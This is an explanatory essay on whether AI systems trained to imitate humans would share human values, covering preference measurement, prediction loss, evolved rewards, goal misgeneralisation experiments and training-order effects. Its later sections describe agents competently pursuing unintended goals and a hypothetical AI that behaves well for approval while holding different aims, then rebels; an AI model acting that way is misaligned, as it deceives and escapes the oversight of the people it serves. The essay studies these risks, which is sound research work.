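# Whether AI Trained to Imitate Humans Would Have Human Values

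## What would it mean for an AI to have values like ours?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their abilities by imitating people. Developers collect a vast amount of human writing and train a neural network to predict, piece by piece, what each writer wrote next. Further training then turns the network into an assistant that answers questions, writes software or carries out tasks on a computer. Developers could also apply prediction training to film of people at work, recordings of whole lives, or measurements of brain activity.

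If an AI learned by imitation to do everything people do, would it also want what people want? On one view, it more or less has to, because nothing could reproduce such rich behaviour without reproducing whatever generates it. On another view, what a mind wants depends on how it came about, and an imitator comes about quite differently from a child. AI assistants already behave much like people. *The persona selection model*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes human-like behaviour as "the default" in AI assistants and adds that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it. Whether these assistants also want what people want is harder to settle, partly because people use the word "values" for several different things.

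### What people say they value, and what drives them

Jessica Taylor, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), separates two of these meanings. One is what people would say about their values if asked in a range of situations. The other is what the goal-seeking parts of the human brain pursue, such as avoiding pain. Taylor thinks "wants" may be the better word for these. People have reasons to misreport their wants, since some answers bring social punishment. So a system could predict everything people say about their values without having acquired their wants. Taylor uses the distinction as one step in a longer argument that AI values will by default differ from human ones, but a reader can accept the distinction without accepting that conclusion.

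Here, human values are what people care about for its own sake, as shown by their motives and choices, not only their words. Economists draw a similar distinction between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, comparing the principles a model endorses when asked a general question with the decisions it makes in concrete scenarios. Choices are better evidence than statements, but different motives can lead to the same choice. Two people might give the same amount to a charity, one to help and the other to look generous.

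Psychologists have tried to measure how far people's stated motives diverge from the motives that drive them. In a picture-story exercise, people write stories about images of social scenes, and coders score the stories for signs of a need for achievement, closeness to others, or power. The same people also describe their motives in a questionnaire. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, pooled 56 samples covering 6,151 people and found a correlation of only 0.13 between the two kinds of measure, so either one accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in the other. For power the correlation was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same result would appear if the stories measured something other than motives, and some psychologists dispute that people are unaware of their own motives. But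 if the method works, people's stories carry traces of motives that their questionnaire answers miss, so the human text an AI learns to imitate contains more than people's descriptions of their own motives.

Stated values are also poor guides to conduct. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, report that in earlier studies general moral values explained at best 4 to 9 percent of the differences in specific moral behaviour. Their own three studies, on matters such as volunteering and following COVID-19 rules, also found weak links. This can happen even when people are sincere, because a general statement of values leaves out the conditions under which each value takes priority. They describe a civil servant who ranks fairness above loyalty and would refuse a friend a permit without due procedure, but would not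 toss a coin to decide whether to save that friend or a stranger from drowning. An imitator that saw enough concrete choices could in principle learn when each value takes priority, which is one reason to train on what people do as well as on what they say they value.

Taylor's distinction is blurry. Upbringing changes what people want as well as what they admit to wanting, and researchers disagree about how much of human motivation comes from genes and how much from experience.

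### Three grades of resemblance

In the weakest sense, an AI has values like ours if it acts as people would in situations like the ones it was trained on. This is fairly easy to test, but passing the test is weak evidence of what the AI wants. An employee who is waiting for a chance to rob the firm may do the same work for years as one who loves it.

A stronger resemblance would also hold in situations unlike those in training, a change that machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. The alignment researcher Abram Demski, replying to esweet's *Curiosity about Aligning Values* (2021), explains how an imitator could have the weaker resemblance without the stronger one. People plan to get what they value, so a close imitation of people will probably also plan and have preferences that guide its plans. Those preferences must match human ones in typical cases, or the imitation would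 fail. They may not match in extreme cases, such as inputs designed to trip the network up. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds that the more alien a system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply in a new case.

In the most demanding sense, two minds share values if they would reach the same conclusions after learning much more and thinking for a very long time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a similar definition of human values, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. It is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* calls this definition "somewhat hand-wavy" and its process of extrapolation loosely defined, which seems fair. Different ways of idealising a person's views may never converge. If so, two humans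 could fail to share values in this sense, and the most anyone could ask of an AI is that its conclusions fall within the range humans would reach.

An AI can have values that people approve of on reflection without behaving as people do. People cheat a little, for example, but most might on reflection approve of an AI that never cheated. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) use this point to argue against the whole idea that machines should copy human values, because people do not even want to have the values they observe in other people.

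### Two causal chains

Human values and AI behaviour each have a history, and the histories join at one point:

- People: genes → innate drives → lifetime learning → culture → behaviour → text or recordings
- AI systems: data → prediction → post-training → AI behaviour

Genes build innate drives, such as hunger, pain avoidance and the wish for others' approval. Different evolutionary pressures might have produced different drives. Over a lifetime, a person learns what satisfies these drives, and much of what they learn comes from the surrounding culture, such as which foods to like and whose approval counts. This sequence is a simplification, because culture and learning influence each other throughout. The resulting values show in behaviour, and a small part of that behaviour leaves a written or recorded trace.

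An AI trained to imitate humans learns from the text they produced, without ever having been hungry or raised by parents. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) grants that training on text is arguably a form of imitative learning, but notes that a language model lacks the social setting in which a child learns. It is an open question whether learning to predict text can recreate these missing influences from their effects on what people write.

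*Nature less than nurture for AIs* discusses why children play with each other. They do so because they want to, and a sceptic attributes this to a play drive, which many other animals also have. If an AI given the same childhood had no wish to play, its childhood would no longer be human-like. If it did have the wish, we would have assumed human motives and could not credit the environment for them. The reply is that an AI could learn to play because playing is useful, since what the other children produce helps a language model predict its own data. This would give the AI a reason to play but not yet a liking for play, and the reason would lapse once play stopped improving its predictions.

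### Copying and reward

Imitation learning means training a system to output what a human would have output in the same situation. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form, a developer records pairs of situations and actions and trains the system to give high probability to the recorded action. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to move among pedestrians by watching them. The pedestrians kept to the right, so the wheelchair did too, and they remark that it would have learned to jostle if it had been trained on a crowded New York street.

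Many AI systems are trained to imitate people, even when the training isn't called imitation. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out in *How common is imitation?* that object-recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures and translation systems copy human translators. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that the next-word prediction used to train language models is also behavioural cloning: the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word.

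Reinforcement learning trains a system with reward scores rather than examples to imitate. The system tries something, receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. Because nobody has to demonstrate the right action, the system can find strategies that no human has used, but somebody still has to decide what earns the reward.

Developers of language models use both imitation and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and the result is a base model. Everything after that is post-training, which usually includes more imitation, on sample conversations, and then reinforcement learning, in which people or other AI systems rate responses and training pushes the model towards the ones they rate highly.

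To continue a politician's speech or an argument between strangers, a base model has to represent what each speaker believes and wants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call the characters a model can act out personas, and propose that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. "The AI's values" could therefore refer to the values of the Assistant or those of the network. In their example, a base model continues a story about David, who gives a friend a lukewarm reference because he covets the same job. It makes sense to ask what David wants, but whether the network wants anything is a different and more doubtful question. Marks and colleagues think it is safer to attribute values to the Assistant than to the network that produces it, though they are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the character explains.

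Some philosophers would doubt that even the Assistant wants anything. According to interpretationism, a system has desires if its behaviour is complex enough that desires explain it best, and those desires are whatever goals its actions promote. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein find suggestive evidence of desires in AI coding agents, which break an objective into subgoals and revise their plans when a step fails. But the objectives come from the user, and small changes in wording can greatly alter the agents' behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. On an interpretationist view, having values partly means behaving consistently across situations, so an AI that resembles people only when a prompt steers it that way has a weak claim to having values at all.

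### What the prediction loss measures

Training needs a number to reduce, called the loss. For each human choice in the data, the model pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice. The average penalty is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is how often people make choice x, and q(x) is the probability the model assigns to x. H(p), the entropy of the human data, measures how unpredictable people's choices are. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one, and is zero when the two are the same.

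Take people who find a wallet. Say 70 percent hand it in and 30 percent keep it, while the model predicts 60 and 40. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

- Cross-entropy: −0.7 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.4 = 0.6325
- Entropy of the human data: −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.6109
- KL divergence: 0.6325 − 0.6109 = 0.0216, or about 0.022

Training can remove the 0.022, but only by getting the model to predict 70 and 30. The 0.6109 remains unless the model gets more information about who found the wallet. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states the general result that the best possible solution is the true distribution of the text, though no real model reaches it. Later training can also undo part of the match. The formula implies that a fully trained model's own entropy should equal its loss, and *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*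 (2026) tested this on several sizes of the language model OLMo 2. The two were equal on whatever data a model had last trained on, but fine-tuning on new examples broke the equality for the original pretraining text.

Training an AI to imitate people rewards it for matching how often they do things, including bad things. If people keep a found wallet three times in ten, a perfect imitator does too. Kim and colleagues similarly observe that a purely imitative machine would be only as honest as the average person. With reinforcement learning, a system rewarded for returning wallets would learn to return nearly all of them, while one rewarded for getting money would learn to keep them.

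The 70/30 split could also come from more than one kind of population. Everyone might sometimes return wallets and sometimes keep them, or seven people in ten might always return them and three never do. If the data contain no clues about who is choosing, the predictor's loss is the same in both cases. If there are such clues, a good predictor learns to tell honest people from dishonest ones and can imitate either, a skill that no single person's values would provide.

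The loss also doesn't determine how the model arrives at its answer. In *LM-GRASP* (2026), a language model learns to put jobs in a good order by imitating a search procedure. The procedure improves a complete ordering through small changes, while the model writes an ordering one job at a time, so it copies the results by a different method. Similarly, a model trained to imitate people could match how often they act generously, but from something other than generosity.

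*Fine-tuning of Language Models with Discriminator* (2018) notes that a loss averaged over what people did gives little weight to what they seldom do. The same holds for situations that seldom arise. Suppose the model has the proportions backwards, 30/70 instead of 70/30, in one situation in a million. The divergence in that situation is 0.339 nats, but it adds only 0.0000003 to the average. Predicting 60/40 instead of 70/30 everywhere would add over 60,000 times as much. A situation that never occurs in the data adds nothing, so two networks that would act in opposite ways there can have exactly the same loss.

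## How did evolution shape what humans care about?

Genes build innate drives, but they cannot encode a person's values in finished form. Most of what a person values takes shape later, as the brain learns. For example, many people care about jazz and freedom of the press, though nobody's genes refer to either.

Two processes, one inside the other, shape what an animal cares about. Over many generations, small genetic differences produce slightly different reward circuits, the parts of the brain that register events as good or bad. Animals with different circuits learn to pursue different things, and the circuits of those that leave more offspring spread. Within one lifetime, an animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever its circuits reward, regardless of how many offspring it has. It can't learn everything it needs to know from whether it survives, because, as Kanagawa and Doya (2025)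 observe in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, individuals cannot learn from death. An animal with no inborn fear of predators would often be killed before it learned to avoid them.

Researchers call the inborn signals primary rewards. Things that predict a primary reward, such as money, can become rewarding through learning and are called secondary rewards. Satisfying curiosity seems to be a primary reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues review experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. If the animals had explored only because they had learned that exploring leads to food, their interest should have faded once it stopped doing so, but it did not. Children also start exploring very soon after birth,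 before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food.

### Why people want things other than descendants

If natural selection favours whoever leaves the most descendants, one might expect it to produce animals that want descendants and nothing else. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, explain why it usually would not. They start from a reward function, a rule that gives a score to each situation the learner can be in, and define the best one by its results:

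r∗ = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)], where h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩ and e ∼ P

A is a learner, R is the set of reward functions it could have, and e is an environment drawn at random from a range of environments P. The learner spends its life in e trying to collect as much of the reward r as it can, which produces a life history h. F(h) is the fitness of that life, such as the number of offspring, and the learner never sees it. To find r∗, one would test each candidate reward function by having the learner live in many environments, then keep the candidate with the highest average fitness.

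Singh and colleagues ran this search in a small simulated world, a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed from one life to the next. Each time step on which the agent was not hungry added one to its fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a 10 percent chance at every step. The agent had a standard learning algorithm and 75,000 steps to live. Of the 3,240 reward functions they compared, this one gave the highest fitness:

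| State of the agent | Adds to fitness? | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | No | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | No | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, but thirsty | Yes | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | Yes | 0.5 |

A reward that copied fitness would have to give the first two states the same score. Many other reward functions led to higher fitness than the best reward of that kind, and all of them gave a hungry agent a lower score if it was also thirsty. In effect, these agents wanted water for its own sake. Fitness was highest when the penalty for thirst was 0.04. Some agents whose rewards favoured drinking more heavily avoided thirst but ate too little.

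With a long enough life, a stable world and a good enough learning algorithm, an agent rewarded only for fitness would also have learned that it needed to drink. Real animals have short lives and limited brains, so rewards for intermediate steps help them. Rewarding something besides fitness made a much larger difference in Singh and colleagues' second paper, where a simulated bird searched corridors for a worm. Each time it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The bird could not see the worm from a distance or keep track of where it had already looked. Rewarded only for eating, it ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, because it kept returning to places where it had once found food. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The bird ate 408.7 with the best reward, which gave nearly seven times as much weight to doing something it had not done recently as to being fed.

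In another of their worlds, food was in boxes, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of the agents' lives. The best reward encouraged agents to open boxes from the start. They spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which looks a lot like play, and already knew how to open them when the food arrived. An inborn liking for play could have spread among young animals for a similar reason.

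The best reward depends on the learner as well as on the world. A bird that could remember where it had looked would have had less need for a taste for novelty, even in the same corridors. Human drives may likewise partly reflect the particular ways in which ancestral brains were slow or forgetful. They also need not be optimal, because natural selection only favours circuits that do better than the rivals around at the time, whereas Singh and colleagues searched almost exhaustively for the best reward.

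### Letting the rewards evolve

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated the evolution of neural circuits that judge how good a situation is. Their creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each creature had two small neural networks. The evaluation network, which was inherited and stayed fixed for life, scored the creature's current situation. The other network chose actions, and it started from inherited settings but learned to repeat whatever had raised the score. The simulation did not label food as good. A creature whose evaluation network gave high scores to carnivores would learn to approach them, and its line would tend to die out.

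Ackley and Littman published no code or statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the experiment in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They ran 4,000 trials of each design and measured how long each population survived, up to 2,000 steps. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted 1,075 steps on average, those with learning alone 1,015, and those with evolution alone 837, slightly worse than moving at random (864). The order was the same when short lists of rules replaced the neural networks. Adding evolution to learning extended average survival by only about 6 percent in the neural version. It is hard to say how much of that gain came from better evaluation, since the agents with both evolution and learning also inherited their starting behaviour.

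Inherited rewards can also go out of date when the world changes. In the simulation described in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), rewards at first favoured a behaviour that turned out to be harmful. The population dropped the behaviour because its reward functions changed. Human genes change far more slowly than human surroundings, which is the usual explanation for why people with plenty of food still crave sugar.

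### Was kindness an accident?

If drives depend on the problems that ancestors faced and the brains they had, a different history might have produced minds without kindness. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start with the example of people wincing when they see someone drop a rock on their own toe. Early humans and their ancestors benefited from predicting one another, including who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each of these animals could use its own similar brain as a model. On this account, they evolved a way to run their own thoughts as if they were someone else, but this did not fully shut off their own feelings. Imagining another's pain therefore hurt a little, and much of human sympathy developed from that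 response.

Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happened with friendship and love. Human ancestors needed allies, mates and relatives before they could reason explicitly about how useful each was. They evolved feelings instead, which merged into a general goodwill that can extend to anyone. A species that became good at arithmetic before it became social might have evolved exact instincts about kinship, so that its members treated a relative who shares 50 percent of their genes differently from one who shares 12.5 percent. They might cooperate only with kin, or when both sides could see the benefit.

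Concern for all people came later still, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit much of it to culture. They argue that the Christian belief that God made every human being was important in ending most slavery, and that it also helped Christianity spread by giving missionaries a reason to travel. They doubt that every cultural path would have led to universal moral concern. But the idea has more than one origin. Before Christianity existed, followers of Mozi in China argued for impartial care, and early Buddhist texts urged goodwill towards all living beings. That makes universal concern seem less like a lucky accident, though none of these movements abolished slavery where it arose, and all of them came from human brains.

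Soares argues more generally in *Niceness is unnatural* that kindness helped human ancestors, for example by winning them allies, but that there are many ways to get such benefits without being kind. A calculating creature could keep its promises only as long as doing so benefited it. The form human kindness took therefore depended on details of the ancestral environment and the human brain.

The story about empathy is the weakest part of the case, and Yudkowsky and Soares call it a guess. Kanagawa and Doya's simulation gives some support to the broader claim that social feelings depend on circumstances. Their prey animals inherited four numbers that set how rewarding they found food, movement, the sight of other prey and the sight of predators. They inherited no behaviour, so each animal had to learn how to act on its likes and dislikes. Kanagawa and Doya ran the default world five times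 with different random starting points. In most runs the prey evolved to like the sight of one another, which led them to form groups. Prey commonly evolved to fear predators too, but in two runs most of them evolved to like the sight of predators, and in those runs the prey also strongly liked company.

In one run, the prey split into a lineage that stayed in groups and a more solitary one that turned away from predators more sharply. The solitary lineage eventually outnumbered the other. When predators were better at catching prey, the prey evolved more fear and more liking for company. When food was scarcer, more of the prey evolved to dislike company. When Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pits, the animals evolved to dislike one another in every reported run. They also evolved to like the pits, probably because uneaten food collected around the pits.

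Liking company is very different from kindness. Nothing like empathy could have evolved in this simulation, because the animals had only four things to like or dislike. But the simulation does show that the same process, starting from nearly the same conditions, can produce either sociable or solitary animals.

Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason found in 2011 that rats learn to open a container to free a trapped cage-mate. Other researchers have suggested that the rats want company more than they want to help. James Burkett and colleagues found in 2016 that prairie voles spend more time grooming a familiar vole after it has been stressed. Meadow voles, a closely related but less sociable species, did not do this, and prairie voles did not do it for strangers.

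These results count against any version of the argument in which concern for others requires a brain as sophisticated as an ape's. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that its roots may go back well before primates. Kindness can depend on a particular history and still be common if that history is common, and many social mammals seem to share some of it. But rats, voles and people are not independent cases, because they inherited much of their brains, and the habit of nursing their young, from the same ancestors. Ants cooperate on a huge scale with no obvious sympathy. The vole results also suggest that concern for familiar companions arises much more easily than concern for strangers. Overall, the animal evidence suggests that kindness is to be expected in social mammals, but gives little reason to expect it in a mind with neither their ancestry nor their social life.

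### How much do genes specify?

All of this assumes that human kindness rests on inborn drives. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, developed one of the more detailed versions of that view. He divides the brain into a part that learns almost everything it knows during life, including the cortex, and a part that genes largely specify, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his account, the second part supplies our drives, including hunger, pain and social drives. Some social drives make other people's feelings matter to us, and some make it pleasant to be liked or admired.

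On this view, culture shapes people through their inborn drives. A child takes up the habits of people it admires, rather than everything it is exposed to, because it has an inborn interest in such people. If so, the same upbringing would affect a mind without those drives differently. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same conclusion about raising an AI like a child.

Other researchers think genes specify much less than this. Alex Turner, who also works on AI alignment, argues that genes could not have attached rewards directly to most things people value. A brain learns its concepts during life, so the neurons that represent death or being respected differ from person to person. Genes are fixed before birth, so they cannot wire a reward to those neurons. They can build detectors for simpler things, such as sugar on the tongue or damage to the skin. If Turner is right, people must develop a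 fear of death or a love of justice from simple rewards and a great deal of learning.

This is a good argument against inborn values with abstract content, but a weaker one against inborn social drives. If genes can build a circuit that responds to a smile or a tone of voice, they do not need to locate the concept of a friend, because learning can then connect that response to whoever is smiling. Evolutionary psychologists also point out that animals have many separate inborn motives, such as those for mating, feeding and avoiding predators, while a theory built on a few simple rewards would predict fewer.

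A stronger version of the learning view is that human values are mostly concepts people learn through language. On this view, the cortex learns to predict sensory input, including speech, and so forms associations around words such as "fair" or "loyal". Rewards and other people's opinions help to make some of these concepts attractive and others repellent. Hunger and pain strongly influence behaviour when they are present, but they offer little guidance to someone who is fed and safe, who must rely on ideas learned from their culture. This is speculative as neuroscience, but it fits the facts that people's values often contradict one another and that a conversation or a book can change them. It also matters for imitation, because a system trained on text is heavily exposed to these same associations.

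The same disagreement came up over Jessica Taylor's argument about AI values. Taylor assumes that evolution strongly influenced what people want, and that socialisation changes those wants less than it changes what they say, because wants are harder to fake. One reply is that socialisation deeply affects wants too, and that what a mind learns from matters far more than its starting point, in both people and AI systems.

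The definition of r∗ suggests how both could be partly right. Singh and colleagues expected inborn rewards to capture whatever stayed the same across environments, and learning to capture whatever varied. In their grid world, agents inherited the dislike of thirst and learned where the water was. Human infants have always depended on other people, so an inborn interest in people and their approval would have been useful everywhere. Which people to please, and how, varied from place to place. It remains an open question how much of an adult's morality is inborn and how much is learned.

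In many countries, attitudes to slavery or women's rights changed enormously within a few generations, while genes hardly changed. Those who stress inborn drives have to explain this. They can reply that the drives stayed the same and people learned new ways to satisfy them, since opponents of slavery once met with disapproval and later won approval. But if the same drives can support both slavery and its abolition, we can't infer much about people's values from their drives.

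People who think values are mostly learned have to explain why teaching sometimes fails. In the twentieth century, several psychologists raised infant chimpanzees in human homes, and none grew up to live as people do. That could be because chimpanzees learn differently, rather than because they want different things. Human cases are harder to explain this way. Children born unable to feel pain are constantly told not to hurt themselves, but they still often injure themselves badly. Some people with psychopathic traits can say what is right and wrong about as well as anyone else but care much less about it, even though they grew up among people who cared and heard the same moral lessons.

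## Why would a different history of feedback lead to different values?

A mind's feedback history is the whole sequence of rewards, errors and corrections that shaped it. Children born unable to feel pain lack one of the most forceful parts of that history, and so do AI systems. In pretraining, AI systems instead get a correction after every fragment of a word, across more text than any person could read. Many AI safety researchers infer that such systems will end up with values unlike ours, even if they learn to act much as we do. The argument has four premises:

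1. Feedback constrains a learner's behaviour only in the situations where the learner receives it.
2. Many different sets of values would lead to the same behaviour in those situations.
3. Which set the learner ends up with depends on its starting point, the order of its experiences and its learning rule, meaning the way it changes in response to feedback.
4. Humans and AI systems differ in all three.

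If the premises are true, an AI could behave just like a person throughout its training and still want something else, but they don't show that it will. The differences between humans and AI systems might be too small to matter, or most of the values that fit the feedback might be ones people would be happy with.

Suppose a robot works at a lost-property desk, and its trainers reward it whenever an item goes back to its owner. It could come to care about reuniting people with their things, or about handing each item to whoever asks for it. These goals recommend different actions only when someone asks for an item that belongs to somebody else. Say this happens once in 1,000 requests. The chance that 1,000 independent requests include no such case is

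0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

So there is a 37 percent chance that nothing in the robot's feedback favours one goal over the other. It takes about 4,600 requests to bring that chance below 1 percent. Then thieves hear about the robot, and half of all requests become false claims. The two goals now lead to different actions half the time, and the chance that they lead to the same actions on all of the next ten requests is less than one in a thousand.

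More training rules out more rival goals, but not all of them. Even after a billion independent cases, there is a 37 percent chance that a goal that disagrees with the intended one once in a billion cases will never have been exposed. There may also be many rival goals. If 1,000 of them each disagreed with the intended goal in one case in 1,000, about seven on average would still match it on all of 5,000 requests. And if the robot learned its job at a desk that thieves never visited, no number of requests there would separate the two goals.

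### The agent that ran past the coin

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate it experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent scored 10 points for reaching the coin and could score no other way. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

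The agent still picked up many coins that happened to lie in its path. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the altered levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. This small difference could come from the standard agent being better at avoiding lava and monsters. Someone who only counted coins might have thought the agent had learned at least some interest in them.

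In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every one made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still tended to collect all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. It had learned to treat keys as something like an end in themselves, much as people can with money.

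To test whether these agents wanted the wrong thing or just failed, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored them on a substitute goal that their training had never rewarded. Agents that did badly on the intended goal did well on the substitute, so they had kept their skills and used them for something else. This is still a thin sense of wanting, because an agent that always runs to the right has a much simpler goal than anything we would call a human value.

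A small amount of well-chosen feedback greatly changed the agent's behavior. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin if just 2 percent of its training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) found that the agent learned to go for coins anywhere in a level even when training varied the coin's position only within the last fifth. These results are encouraging because developers do not have to train a system on every situation it will meet. But the researchers knew which two goals they wanted to tell apart. With a more complicated system, developers may not think of the rival goal, and then they won't know what to vary.

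### Does the order of training matter?

Researchers can test premise 3 by giving similar learners different histories of feedback. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal throughout, and others had one goal for 3 million steps and then another for 3 million more. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, putting both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

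The agents had mostly consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training had required this. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects, with one score per object, correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Agents also kept some of their preference for features of their first goal after training moved on to the second.

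Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an agent places some value on each feature, and an object is worth the sum of its features. In the simplest case, where all features are equally easy to learn and the agent never confuses them, training on a goal changes the values like this:

new w = w + [(T − φ·w) / (φ·φ)] φ

Here w lists the values the agent places on the features, φ has a 1 for each feature the goal has and a 0 for the others, and T is the total value at which training stops changing anything. In other words, training adds the same amount to each of the goal's features until they sum to T. Take T = 1 and an agent that starts with no preferences. Training on a red cross gives red and cross 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, red already supplies half the total, so red and diamond gain only 0.25 each. Reversing the order reverses the agent's taste in shapes:

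| Training order | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both agents have had the same training in total. The agent in the first row would still prefer a red cross (1.25) to a red diamond (1.00), even though its latest training rewarded only red diamonds.

Brown and Young found strong order effects in their real agents when the two goals shared a feature. Across all the agents, though, a version of the model that ignored order predicted nearly as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation. They also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals.

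The starting point matters too, because networks learn to use some features more readily than others. Brown and Young's agents mostly chose by shape rather than colour. One of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Both groups used the same learning algorithm to train neural networks on images of mazes, yet one found a preference for shape and the other for colour. The difference in objects may fully explain this, but either result would have been hard to predict.

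*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings for language models, using survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. The researchers first produced eleven versions of one model, ranging from always siding with the Republican majority to nearly always siding with the Democratic one. They then tried to make each version even-handed. Training the versions further to imitate sample answers, with both parties equally represented, brought all of them close to an even split. Training on balanced pairs of preferred and rejected answers left each version close to where it had started. When the training sequence included reinforcement learning, some versions stayed lopsided whatever mixture of answers the researchers used.

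One likely reason is that this kind of reinforcement learning compares the rewards for several of the model's own answers. A model that nearly always gives the same answer provides little to compare, so it learns little. Early values can therefore persist without any intention on the model's part. People may do something similar when they avoid company or books that might change their minds. However, the experiment used survey questions, so it measured something closer to a model's stated values than to its goals.

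A model's training history can affect what it learns next, even when its current behaviour doesn't reveal that history. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that matched on following instructions, refusing requests and general ability. They still diverged after identical further training because they had been trained on different text late in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models whose pretraining included more positive writing about AI stayed better aligned than others after the same post-training, which included over two million conversations.

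Chance seems to matter less. Developers start each training run from a random seed, a number that determines the network's initial settings and often the order of its data. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 pretraining runs of small language models and found highly consistent results, with a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models with different seeds become less alike partway through training, and that larger ones then become more alike again while the smallest never do. Some traits are less stable. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), certain cognitive biases were almost absent with one seed and strong with another, though the averages were steady. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in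 Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports the widest spread, from 26 to 67 percent success after the same training, but this measures how well agents reached their goals, not which goals they had.

So a system's history affects what it ends up pursuing, sometimes strongly. But these experiments all compare machines of much the same design, so they don't measure how much difference it makes to be a language model instead of a child.

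### Would aliens be closer to us than AI?

Jessica Taylor explicitly assumes, without trying to prove it, that the human brain contains one or more parts that work roughly like goal maximisers, and that what these parts aim for depends significantly on our evolutionary history. If both assumptions hold, an AI without that history would not arrive at the same values by default.

Taylor adds that different values could cause trouble because solving hard problems usually takes some reasoning about consequences, and an AI that is good at this and understands the world may come to care about how the world turns out. Its good behaviour would be weak evidence about its values, since almost any agent that depends on people's approval has a reason to do what they ask. Taylor expects humans and AI systems to differ most when they stop conforming, because a person who rebels against an employer usually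 still has human aims, while an AI that rebelled would have its own.

Taylor also claims that intelligent aliens would be closer to us than an AI built without special effort, though still further from us than we are from each other. Aliens would presumably have evolved too, so they would need energy and have reasons to avoid injury, and they might raise young or depend on allies. But the simulated prey described earlier evolved to be either sociable or solitary under nearly the same conditions, so a shared origin in natural selection doesn't guarantee similar values. Taylor is probably right about the aliens if values come mostly from inborn drives. But if they come mostly from what a mind learns, a language model could well be closer to us, because it has learned from billions of pages of human writing and no alien has.

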